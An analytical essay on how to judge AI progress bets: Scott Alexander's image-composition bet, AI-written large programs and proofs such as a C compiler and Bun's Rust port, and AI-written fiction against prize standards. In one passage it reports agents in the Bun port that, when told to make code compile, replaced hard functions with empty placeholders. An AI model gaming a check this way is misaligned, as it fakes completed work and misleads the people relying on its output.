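- stained glass: a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth;
- oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat;
- digital art: a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail;
- 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick;
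- pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

On 1 June 2025, the best image model available, chosen by Alexander, would make ten images for each of the five prompts. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct "in every particular". If the two men disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would judge.

Three months after making the bet, Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had won. Google's Imagen did not generate images of people, so he had replaced them with robots. He judged that it passed the cat, llama and basketball prompts. It was doubtful whether the robot counted as a farmer, but it wore a hat, and Alexander made allowances because the original bet didn't involve robots. He was stricter with DALL-E 2 in the same post, failing it because its farmer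 stood in front of the cathedral instead of inside. PARTI, another Google model, passed two prompts and got a third right on its 11th image, one over the limit of ten.

Commenters objected, and Surge AI, which employs people to rate AI output, showed the Imagen pictures to ten raters. Nine accepted the best cat. Five accepted the best llama, and some doubted that the globe near its tail was a bell. Nobody thought the robot looked like a farmer. Surge AI also asked raters to guess the prompts from the images, and none of the guesses it published included a farmer, a cathedral or a bell on a tail. Alexander withdrew his claim in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 245* and apologised to Vitor.

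The argument then moved to prediction markets, where Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) made the result depend on whether Edwin Chen, the head of Surge AI, was satisfied. Forecasters put the chance at 90%, but Chen was not satisfied. He reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (2024) that DALL-E 3 had passed two prompts, with nine correct cats out of ten and two correct farmers. It came close to passing a third. In one picture the fox wore lipstick but floated in front of the astronaut. In another the astronaut held the fox, but one person who described the picture saw a cherry in the fox's mouth and another saw a tongue.

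The scores depended on the grader as well as on the model:

| Images made | Model | Grader | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3, later withdrawn |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | A LessWrong post | 4 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
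| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander | 5 |

Alexander seems to have graded the same pictures as the LessWrong post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*. He disagreed with the post about the fox, which he said still had no lipstick. Three prompts were enough to win, but Alexander could not reach Chen for a ruling, so he waited for the deadline.

By then OpenAI's GPT-4o had got all five right on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Even so, Gwern had to allow for the picture's yellow tint to count the basketball as red.

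Vitor conceded but complained that Alexander had not consulted him before changing the terms or before announcing, withdrawing and re-announcing victory. Alexander accepted the complaint and apologised in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*. His final account of the bet had said that "we agreed" on the robots, which is hard to reconcile with Vitor's complaint.

### Exact criteria and trusted judges

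In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, a problem known as contamination. A company could also have trained a model on many similar pictures. Marcus soon found other prompts that GPT-4o failed. One asked for a stage with a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and three other odd characters, and GPT-4o got it wrong in all four attempts.

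Contamination probably doesn't explain the result. Alexander replied that GPT-4o also handled new prompts of about the same difficulty, and Marcus himself reported that it had correctly drawn a nightclub scene in which a scientist balances a red basketball on a blue frisbee. But Marcus was right that the ability had limits. Alexander's victory post had already included a prompt that GPT-4o didn't get quite right, which combined the fox, the raven, the basketball and a newspaper headline. The five prompts measured real progress, but a model could pass three of them without mastering compositionality.

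Vitor had spotted another weakness years earlier. In a comment on a post by Marcus (2022), he wrote that taking the best of ten images made the task too easy. He had noticed this soon after agreeing to the terms but felt he couldn't back out. He still thought a sloppy bet was useful for making people's intuitions more precise.

Exact criteria stop people from changing the standard later, but AI companies can also train specifically to meet them. A reader of the Marcus-Brundage bet made this point by citing Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Looser criteria, such as using prizes as a proxy for literary quality, are harder to train for but leave judges more room to disagree. The five prompts were very concrete, yet people still argued over what counted as a bell, a farmer and the colour red.

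New test items and independent graders help make results credible. First Proof, a project by 11 mathematicians, tested AI systems on ten small theorems from papers its members had written but not yet released. OpenAI and Google posted answers to all ten, and experts disagreed about whether one of Google's proofs was valid, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. The First Proof team also couldn't rule out undisclosed human help. For the second round, it plans to hire anonymous reviewers and run any unreleased models itself.

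The Marcus-Brundage judges have enough discretion to do the same. They could choose films and novels just before release and run the systems themselves. The two bettors could also agree now on who will judge, how many attempts each system gets and whether a person may choose among the results. Agreeing will be harder once they know which terms would decide the bet.

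## Can people or AI systems write 10,000 lines of code without a bug?

Task 6 requires an AI system to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language specification or from exchanges with a non-expert, without gluing together libraries. The judges have some room to interpret each condition.

Length is the easiest condition to check, but it is a poor measure of how hard a program is to write. A reader of Marcus and Brundage's post pointed out that an operating-system kernel or a compiler is far harder to write than a new version of Substack, the newsletter site where the bet appeared. The reader also estimated that 10,000 lines of Prolog can express hundreds of times as much logic as 10,000 lines of Cobol, so the same program could meet the 10,000-line requirement in one language and fall short of it in another.

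"Reliably" means that a single lucky success isn't enough, but the terms don't specify a success rate. A plain-language specification could be one sentence or 500 numbered requirements. Exchanges with a non-expert presumably allow the system to ask questions, which is how programmers usually find out what a client wants. The rule about libraries can't ban all of them, because almost every program uses its language's standard library. It probably excludes short programs that rely on large packages written by other people to do most of the task.

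"Bug-free" is the hardest condition to interpret. A bug is a difference between what a program does and what it should do, so identifying one requires knowing what the program should do. For example, Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript, can read text files that use two bytes per unit of text. When such a file had an odd byte left over, the old version of Bun ignored it, while a new version crashed. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) counts this as a bug because the new version was supposed to behave like the old one. If a non-expert had simply asked for a program that reads text files, most people would still call the crash a bug, but the request wouldn't settle whether the program should ignore the stray byte or report a damaged file. A specification that settled every such case might be as long as the program.

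### Why passing tests is not enough

Even with an exact specification, tests can reveal bugs but can't show that there are none. A test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the right answer. For example, a program that averages a list by dividing the total by the number of entries will pass on every list except an empty one. Testing every input is rarely possible. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

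Random testing can give an upper bound on how often a program fails. If the program passes N tests drawn at random from the inputs it will receive in use, its failure rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. A million passes would put the rate below about three in a million. That may be good enough for a website, but the program could still have a bug, and an attacker can look for the rare input that triggers it.

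The seL4 kernel shows how much testing can miss. A kernel is the core part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Researchers wrote seL4 and then proved that its code matched a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what it should do. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before the main proof work on that code began, and the proof work found another 144. The earlier testing and use had caught a tenth of these 160 bugs, though longer testing would surely have found more, since the kernel was still new.

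### How many bugs people leave

If bugs occur independently at an average rate of d per 1,000 lines, a 10,000-line program contains 10d bugs on average and has none with probability e^(−10d). For a 90% chance of no bugs, d must be about 0.0105, or about one bug per 95,000 lines.

Two kernels written by people have measured bug rates. The 144 bugs in seL4 were in the 7,500 lines of C that the proof covers, or 19 per 1,000 lines. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) found 11 bugs in the 6,657 lines of xv6, a small Unix-like system used for teaching, while proving a theorem about it in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. That is about 1.7 per 1,000 lines. The rates aren't directly comparable, because seL4 was new code and xv6 had been in use for years.

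| Bugs per 1,000 lines | Example | Expected bugs in 10,000 lines | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | seL4 before its proof | 192 | Practically zero |
| 1.7 | xv6 before its proof | 17 | About 1 in 15 million |
| 1 | Hypothetical | 10 | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | Hypothetical | 1 | 37% |
| 0.01 | Hypothetical | 0.1 | 90% |

Bugs in real programs aren't independent, which makes an occasional clean program more likely. Suppose one program in ten comes from a team that makes no mistakes, and the rest have 1.1 bugs per 1,000 lines. The average is still about 1, but the chance that a random program has no bugs is 10% instead of 0.005%. This does little to meet the "reliably" requirement, since nine programs in ten still have bugs.

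People can do much better than these rates if they prove their code correct, but this is expensive. The proof for the seL4 kernel is 200,000 lines long, written by hand and checked by a program. Trustworthy Systems estimates that the whole project, including design, coding and new research tools, took about 25 person-years, and that a second attempt would take fewer than ten. *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) puts the cost at less than $400 per line of code, excluding one-off spending on tools. Pistachio, a comparable kernel with no proof, was only two to three times cheaper.

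At $400 per line, 10,000 lines would cost $4 million, and 25 person-years is more than a thousand person-weeks. Both are far above the bet's suggested limits for each task.

Even seL4 does not meet task 6. The proof covers 7,500 lines, not 10,000, and omits 1,200 lines of start-up code and 600 lines of assembly language. According to the seL4 project's website, testing is still useful for code whose behaviour the proof assumes. The researchers also worked from a formal specification, much more exact than anything a non-expert would provide.

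Still, proofs do remove bugs that testing finds in other software. The same website quotes a study that tested compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions for a processor, using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Csmith found bugs in the middle stage of every compiler tested except CompCert, which has a proof of correctness. The researchers used about six years of processor time looking for errors in CompCert.

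### A C compiler and a port of Bun

In February 2026 AI agents produced a program ten times longer than task 6 requires. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, set 16 agents to work on a compiler for the C language. The agents ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. They wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, for just under $20,000. They had no internet access and used only Rust's standard library. The compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

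Of the large programs that AI built in 2026, this one probably came closest to the specification in task 6. Carlini asked for an optimising compiler, written from scratch, that was compatible with the established compiler GCC and could compile Linux. He specified some of the design, but not in detail. However, he is an expert, and the agents worked from much more than his request. Most of his effort went into tests and feedback. He found high-quality test suites, wrote checking programs and added a system to stop new code from breaking old code.

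When the agents reached the Linux kernel, they all got stuck on the same bug and kept overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel with GCC and only the remaining files with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was probably in those files, so each agent could work on a different part. GCC was in effect an exact specification for the new compiler, but few clients already have a finished version of the program they want.

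The compiler has many known faults. It relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors. Its own assembler and linker, which do the last steps of producing a runnable program, are still somewhat buggy. It fails to build some projects, and the code it produces is less efficient than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. Chris Lattner, who created the Clang compiler, reviewed the code and called it a "competent textbook implementation" (quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog).

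The compiler clearly meets the length and library requirements, arguably meets the specification requirement, and fails on bugs. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. The models improved rapidly, but it is unknown how often Opus 4.6 would succeed if Carlini repeated the experiment.

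In a larger project, Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, used AI in May 2026 to translate 535,496 lines of Bun from the language Zig into Rust, which can detect many memory errors before a program runs. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic, which makes the model, had bought Bun the previous December, so Sumner was describing his own employer's product. The translation took 11 days, with about 64 agents running at once at the peak, and cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

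He first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. After that he mostly monitored the agents. When they kept making the same mistake, he changed their instructions instead of fixing the code himself. At one point, agents told to make the code compile were replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders. At least two other agents reviewed each agent's code. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to look for errors.

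Before Sumner merged the new version into the main code, it passed all of Bun's existing tests on six platforms. On one version of Linux, that meant 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million checks. By early July, however, he knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the old version but not in the new one. All 19 have since been fixed.

One regression came from code inside a debugging check. Zig ran this code in every version of the program, but Rust leaves such checks out of the version that users get, so the program worked for developers testing it and failed for some users. In another case, an agent left a temporary value in place that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which was too few for some real projects.

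Nineteen regressions in about 780,000 lines of Rust is 0.024 per 1,000 lines. At that rate, a 10,000-line program would have a 78% chance of containing no bugs. But the figure counts only new bugs that people found in the first eight weeks. It excludes old bugs that the agents copied, including at least one off-by-one error. Bun's developers have also begun testing its parsers (the parts that read code and data files) around the clock with unusual inputs, which had led to about 15 proposed fixes by July.

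The port easily exceeds 10,000 lines, but it was not written from a plain-language specification. The old program defined the correct behaviour in nearly every case, and its test suite could check the new version because the tests were in a third language. Bun also relies on several large C and C++ libraries, including the engine that runs JavaScript in Apple's Safari browser. The Rust version was still good enough for a widely used product. Sumner reports that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code switched to it in June and that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) found that his own copy of Claude Code contained a version of Bun newer than the latest public release, which supports the claim that Anthropic had switched.

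### AI-written programs with a machine-checked proof

Proofs used to take too much work for most software, but AI agents are changing that. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026), a report written by agents, describes a small JavaScript engine that agents wrote together with its proof in four weeks, guided by one researcher. The engine has about 6,500 lines of C and the proof has about 485,000 lines of Lean, or about 75 lines of proof per line of code, compared with about 27 for seL4.

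The engine speeds up JavaScript by generating machine code while a program runs. Browsers use the same technique, and mistakes in it are a common source of security holes. The theorem is that, in a mathematical model of a Linux process, the finished program never crashes on any input. It covers all the machine code the engine could generate. Work on the proof also exposed bugs, including one where the engine didn't check whether a step had succeeded.

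But an engine that never crashes can still give wrong answers. One that calculated 2 + 2 as 5 would satisfy the theorem. The developers check the answers by comparing the engine's output with that of Node.js, an established program for running JavaScript, so correctness still depends on testing. The engine is also too short for task 6, at 6,500 lines, though it meets even a strict reading of the library rule because the agents wrote their own C library. Ebner plans to release the code and proofs but hasn't yet, so outsiders can't rerun the checks.

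*CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that agents translated the CompCert compiler from one proof language, Rocq, to another, Lean, in six weeks. The original modules contain 149,038 lines, well over 10,000. The first version of CompCert was 42,000 lines long and took about three person-years. CompCert's proof also covers more than SafeJIT's. It shows that the compiler preserves a program's meaning when it translates C into assembly language. But as with Bun, the agents were translating something that people had already designed, and they started with the program, its specification and a complete proof.

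For xv6, people had written the program and agents helped to write the proof. The proof took 102 days and came to about 1.6 million lines. The two researchers planned the approach in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. They proved, for example, that when a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or one of a short list of errors.

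That statement is exact, but a system that printed nothing would also satisfy it, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the kernel to confirm that it responds. They reject the description "bug-free" as vague and claim only the theorem they proved. They also found a mistake in the official model of the processor on which their proof depends. A proof based on a faulty model could pass every check and still be wrong about the real machine.

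*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), by a single researcher directing Claude agents, claims broader verification, covering everything from an application down to the processor. Lean again checked the mathematics, but it can't check whether a theorem describes what a user wants.

*Vero* (2026), a benchmark of 43 projects in which agents write programs and proofs together, has the same limitation. Its automatic audit can show that a program could satisfy a specification, but not that the specification is right or complete, so people reviewed every specification by hand. The results suggest that agents have more trouble organising a whole project than proving individual facts.

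Task 6 therefore sets two conditions that are hard to meet together. The only known way to establish that a program has no bugs is to prove that it meets a formal specification, but the task starts from a request in plain language. Someone has to translate that request into mathematics, and a non-expert can't tell whether the translation is right. Translation is also the weak point of task 10.

| Program | More than 10,000 lines | Plain-language specification | No gluing of libraries | Bug-free |
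|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Yes, 100,000 | Partly, with GCC as a reference | Yes | No, many known faults |
| Bun port | Yes, about 780,000 | No, translated from Zig | Mostly, but relies on large libraries | No, 19 known regressions |
| SafeJIT | No, 6,500 | Partly, with a researcher guiding | Yes | Proved not to crash, but not proved correct |
| CompCert4Lean | Yes, but the count includes proofs | No, translated from Rocq | Yes | Inherits a proof of correctness |

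None of these projects measured reliability, since each reports one finished program and not how many attempts out of ten would succeed.

### Bug-free, or no worse than a person

The creator of a prediction market on the 2022 version of this task thought "bug-free" was silly and impossible to test. Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* requires at least 10,000 lines with no more bugs than a person's version of the same program. The AI can use libraries, but no more than human programmers do. It can ask follow-up questions, run tests and submit several versions, much as a hired consultant would. It only needs to handle typical projects that a median programmer at a big technology company could do. The creator gives an efficient optimising compiler as an example of something it doesn't have to write, so Carlini's project was harder than the market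 requires.

A system that passed the literal version of the test would be more dependable than almost any human programmer, which would matter a great deal in software for aircraft or medical equipment. But failure would be weak evidence about whether AI had reached human level, because people fail too. Under Manifold's reading, success would mean AI could take over a typical mid-sized project without a loss of quality, and failure would mean people still did the job better.

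The structure of the bet supports Manifold's reading. The code task is probably one of the bet's two expert-level tasks, but if experts can't write 10,000 lines without a bug, the task doesn't belong in that group when read literally. However, both men agreed to the words "reliably" and "bug-free", so Marcus could fairly complain if the judges applied an easier standard.

The Bun port comes closest to being evidence on the second reading. The new version fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version, while the translation introduced 19. By that count, the AI version has fewer known bugs than the human one. But some of the fixes came from the team's work after the port. The agents also benefited from five years of human debugging and didn't have to work out from a client's description what Bun should do.

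A fairer comparison would give the same plain-language request to an AI system and a professional programmer, then have testers look for bugs without knowing who wrote which program. One pair of programs wouldn't be enough, because a difference between 10 bugs in the AI's program and 16 in the person's could easily be due to chance. Counts of that size typically vary by three or four either way. Ten pairs with the same averages would give totals of 100 and 160, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

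Paying people to write their programs would probably be the most expensive part of the test. Carlini's agents wrote 100,000 lines for less than $20,000. At the Pistachio kernel's cost of roughly $130 to $200 per line, people would need between $1.3 million and $2 million to write one 10,000-line program. An ordinary business application should be much cheaper per line than a kernel, but ten of them would still cost far more than the $22,000 at stake in the bet. The judges could save money by choosing programs that people have already written and asking the AI to build each one from a description. Those programs would have to be private, because the AI may have trained on public ones.

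## Can an AI system write a prize-worthy book or screenplay, and how would anyone know?

To pass tasks 7 and 8, an AI system must write a book as good as those that win Pulitzers and a screenplay as good as those that win Oscars, though neither has to win a prize. Nobody can test a novel the way Bun's developers tested their code, so the judges of the bet must decide how good the work has to be.

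### What "calibre" could mean

Columbia University gives six Pulitzer Prizes for books each year. The fiction prize is for "distinguished fiction by an American author, preferably dealing with American life", according to the Pulitzer Prizes' *Books Submission FAQ, Guidelines and Requirements*. The 2026 prize went to Daniel Kraus's *Angel Down*, a First World War novel told in a single sentence, and Shelf Awareness' *2026 Pulitzer Prize Winners* (2026) lists two finalists. "Pulitzer-calibre" could therefore cover only each year's winner, or the winner and both finalists. It most naturally covers every novel that a reasonable jury might have picked, though that is also the vaguest reading.

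The people who judge the Pulitzer Prize don't always agree with each other. Juries nominate books, and a separate board chooses the winner. In 2012 the fiction jury nominated three novels, and the board gave the prize to none of them.

Non-fiction, unlike a novel, needs reliable sources. The history prize is for a "distinguished and appropriately documented" book, so a few invented sources could keep an otherwise excellent one from winning. Steven Rosenbaum has acknowledged that his book about truth in the age of AI contains quotations that AI made up, according to The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*. If task 7 requires both fiction and non-fiction, as its wording suggests, a system that wrote superb novels but invented quotations in its non-fiction would fail.

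Screenplays are hard to judge for a different reason. A film needs a qualifying cinema release to compete for an Oscar, so voters can see how the script works once it has been acted, directed and edited. The judges of the bet will probably have only the script, and a script that reads well may make a bad film, or the reverse.

### Could an AI work win?

An AI-written screenplay can't win an Oscar. Under the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars*, AI tools would "neither help nor harm" the chances of a film released in 2025, although voters were to consider how far a human was at the heart of the work. A year later, the *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) required screenplays to be human-authored and allowed the Academy to ask how film-makers had used AI. The Academy's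 president, Lynette Howell Taylor, told reporters that "humans have to be at the center of the creative process" (Euronews, 2026). The Academy's announcement doesn't specify how much AI help a human author may take.

The entry guidelines for the 2027 Pulitzer Prizes don't mention AI, but they effectively rule out an AI system as the author of a book, because the author must be a US citizen, a permanent resident or someone whose longtime home is the United States. Anyone may submit a book, including a self-published one, and a person could still enter an AI-written book under their own name. Journalists have had to disclose their use of AI since 2024, and the requirement will extend to books from 2027, according to The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners disclose AI*. Marjorie Miller, who administers the prizes, said AI might not be appropriate for writing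 and editing.

The calendar matters more to the bet than the rules do. An AI-written book could win a Pulitzer Prize before the bet's deadline only if somebody has already entered it, because entries for the 2027 book prizes closed on 15 October 2026. Books first published in 2027 will compete for prizes announced in spring 2028, after the deadline.

Some organisers go further than either body. New Zealand's Ockham awards excluded two novels by well-known authors because the publisher had used AI to make the covers, as Qazinform's *AI covers push two authors out of top literary prize* reports. Exclusion from a prize therefore isn't evidence that the writing is bad. The judges will need a substitute for a prize, and researchers have tried several on short passages.

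### AI against trained writers

The most careful comparison is in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), by Tuhin Chakrabarty, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, and two colleagues, Ginsburg and Dhillon. They recruited 28 writers from leading American MFA programmes in creative writing. Each writer received 20 excerpts by an acclaimed author, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of another passage by the same author. The writer then wrote that passage in the author's style, in up to 450 words. The writers were paid $75 for each passage they wrote and had no time limit.

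The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same prompt for 50 authors. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the target passage.

Readers then saw two unlabeled excerpts, one by AI and one by a human, and chose the better-written one. For a separate question about style, they also saw the original passage. The readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public. The table shows how often they chose the AI text.

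| Question | Readers | AI with a prompt only | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better written? | MFA writers | 27% | 58% |
| Which is better written? | General readers | 57% | 70% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | MFA writers | 29% | 74% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | General readers | 51% | 80% |

The percentages for fine-tuned AI are the researchers' own estimates, and those for prompted AI follow from their odds ratios. The odds ratios look more dramatic than the percentages because the researchers divide the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human text. The MFA writers' 58% preference, for example, becomes 1.87 (about 1.37 divided by about 0.73).

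A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reports different figures. Experts preferred human writing to that of prompted AI in 82.7% of cases, but preferred the AI writing in 62% of cases after fine-tuning. The two papers appear to share the same excerpts and expert judges, so the second isn't an independent replication. The companion paper counts the majority vote of three experts for each pair, which exaggerates any preference. If three readers each have an independent 58% chance of choosing the AI text, the majority will choose it 62% of the time.

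The biggest limitation for the bet is that the prompt supplied the content. One prompt described the last scene of Ottessa Moshfegh's novel *My Year of Rest and Relaxation*, in which the narrator watches footage of the September 11 attacks and sees a falling woman who resembles her lost friend. Moshfegh invented that scene, and the AI and the MFA writers only had to put it into words. Chakrabarty and colleagues rightly reply that literary writing still requires deliberate choices of words, syntax and voice, but a novelist also has to think of something worth writing about.

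The human writers were also imitating the acclaimed authors' styles. The researchers didn't use the authors' originals because readers might have recognised them or found them online. The result therefore shows that other MFA writers think fine-tuned AI can imitate Moshfegh slightly better than a talented MFA writer can, but it doesn't show that AI can write as well as Moshfegh herself.

The number of AI texts was also small, as each of the 30 fine-tuned models wrote one excerpt, which the researchers paired with three human ones. The AI excerpts were preferred in more than half of the quality judgments for 28 of the 30 authors, but this count combines both groups of readers, and general readers made 21 of the 24 judgments on each pair.

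All three models date from 2024, so the low score for prompted AI may be out of date. In March 2026 the New York Times published a quiz with five pairs of short paragraphs, some by well-known writers such as Cormac McCarthy and Ursula Le Guin (Cobb County Courier, *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?*). More than 86,000 readers took part, and 54% preferred the AI text, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. With so many readers, chance hardly affects the 54%, but another five pairs could easily have given a different result. The blogger mleddy (2026), in *AI or Humans?*, points out that AI had picked the human passages and that not all of them were especially good.

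### Experts, ordinary readers and buyers

The readers in the companion study had to explain their choices. General readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often called a passage "easier to follow". Experts wrote about narrative voice, the inner life of characters, imagery and syntax, and how these contributed to the overall meaning.

This makes reader preference a poor measure of Pulitzer calibre. *Angel Down* is one sentence long, and readers who want easy prose would probably choose something else. General readers also favoured the prompted AI text over the MFA writers' text in 2024, so AI might have passed a test based on their preferences before Marcus and Brundage made the bet.

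Experts are closer to a prize jury than general readers are, but they disagree too. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. On the quality of prompted AI writing, agreement was 0.41 among the MFA writers and 0.08 among the general readers. After fine-tuning, the figures were 0.67 and 0.12. Replacing one expert on a panel of three could easily change the verdict, and experts from similar courses may share tastes that a Pulitzer jury doesn't.

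Judges should not know which texts an AI wrote. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, had 556 people and 13 AI models evaluate passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* alongside versions by GPT-4. The passages appeared without labels, with correct labels or with false ones. Both the people and the models favoured text labelled as human. A panel that knows it is reading an AI novel may therefore mark it down, even if its members try to be fair.

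Judging a book by its sales avoids the problem of choosing judges, and the survey forecasts of an AI bestseller use this standard. But sales also depend on publicity, price and the popularity of the genre. AI-generated books have already become popular on Amazon's Kindle store, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues, but that doesn't show they are of Pulitzer calibre.

### From passages to whole books

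A 450-word passage is less than half a per cent of a 100,000-word novel. Chakrabarty and colleagues chose this length partly because they thought models couldn't yet sustain the plot, themes and quality of a long narrative without help, though they expected this to change.

Most research on longer AI fiction counts contradictions. *Lost in Stories* (2026) introduced ConStory-Bench, a benchmark that measures consistency errors per 10,000 words in stories of about that length. Most models made many errors, and GPT-5 with reasoning did best. Models usually made more errors when they invented a story from scratch than when they continued or expanded an existing one, which makes task 7 harder.

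An automatic judge counts the errors, and it may overcount them. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), human readers checked 36 AI stories written with three different methods. They confirmed four of the eight errors the judge had flagged and found one it had missed. By the human count, the most consistent method produced one error in 12 short stories, or roughly one per 100,000 words, which is about the length of a novel. That rate rests on a single error and probably doesn't carry over to novels, because a book ten times as long has about a hundred times as many pairs of passages that could contradict each other.

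Errors are hard to measure in novel-length stories. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) describes a system that plans an outline, writes a story chapter by chapter and updates a record of the story's facts after each chapter. For an earlier version of the system, the measured error rate fell by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by about 40% again between 50,000 and 100,000. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a story five times as long had only 1.8 times as many errors. The researchers concluded that the rate falls with length even when the writing is no better. They now ask the judge to look for errors only in roughly the last 10,000 words, and to check that passage against all the earlier text.

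*From Personas to Plot* (2026) evaluates quality as well as consistency in stories of 20 and 100 pages. AI judges annotated the stories and scored them against a rubric. The researchers read samples and found that the text generally justified the verdicts, but agreeing with a verdict after seeing it is easier than reaching it independently. The study also compares AI methods with each other, not with human authors.

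None of these studies compares a complete AI novel with a complete human one. A story without contradictions can still have the faults that writers found in earlier AI fiction, which *Fabula* (2026) lists as repetition, clichés, a lack of subtext, and moralising, predictable endings. Some of these faults barely show in 450 words, because someone reading a single passage can't tell whether the story ends predictably or whether a striking phrase becomes tiresome through repetition.

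One reader of Marcus and Brundage's post suggested giving judges books or screenplays they had never read and asking which ones AI had written. The AI would pass if the judges grouped its work with the human award winners. This tests whether a book seems human rather than whether it is great, so a mediocre novel by a person would pass too. The test would be more informative if it included competent novels that had won no prizes and the judges ranked all the books by quality. If the judges couldn't tell the prize winners from the other human novels, their failure to tell the AI novel from the prize winners would be little evidence of its quality. The human books would also have to be new, since judges are likely to know last year's winner.

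Such a test would be expensive. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid experts $75 to judge the quality of ten pairs of excerpts, which totaled at most 9,000 words. At that rate, paying one expert to read a 100,000-word novel would cost about $830, and having five experts each read ten AI novels and ten human ones would cost about $83,000.

### Published books and prize entries

Prize judges and publishers' editors have already done something like a blind test of AI writing, since they thought they were reading human work. But outsiders rarely know how much a person contributed.

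The best-documented case dates from 2023, when Shen Yang, a journalism professor in China, used 66 prompts over three hours to generate a 43,000-word draft of *Land of Memories*, a science-fiction story about amnesiac robots. He cut it to fewer than 6,000 words, and it won a national science-fiction award, according to South China Morning Post's *A Chinese professor used AI to write a science fiction novel*. Only one judge knew beforehand that AI had been used. Another recognised the style and voted against the story, saying it "lacked emotion". The story wouldn't count for task 7, because Shen steered the writing and cut about 86% of the draft.

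In other cases, AI use is only suspected. Mia Ballard self-published her horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. It had positive early reviews and thousands of reader ratings before many readers began to suspect AI use, according to The Washington Times (2026). The publisher Hachette had sold 1,800 print copies in Britain when it withdrew the book and cancelled the American edition, according to The Nightly's *Buzzy Horror novel Shy Girl cancelled for AI use*. Pangram, a program that tries to detect AI writing, had classed 78% of the novel as AI-generated. That figure doesn't show who devised the plot or how much a person edited the text.

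Detectors can also be wrong. Jamir Nazir's "The Serpent in the Grove" was the Caribbean winner of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize, and the judges called its language "sublime". Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies AI, then ran the story through the detector Pangram, which classed all of it as AI-generated. Nazir denied using AI. According to Prospect's *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, the Commonwealth Foundation investigated, said it was satisfied with his denial and named him the overall winner.

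In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the AI detector Pangram flagged none of the 150 human excerpts, but with so small a sample, its false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 2%. At that rate, a competition with 1,000 human entries could see 20 false accusations. Pangram caught 97% of the excerpts from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models, so a cheat willing to fine-tune a model could probably avoid detection.

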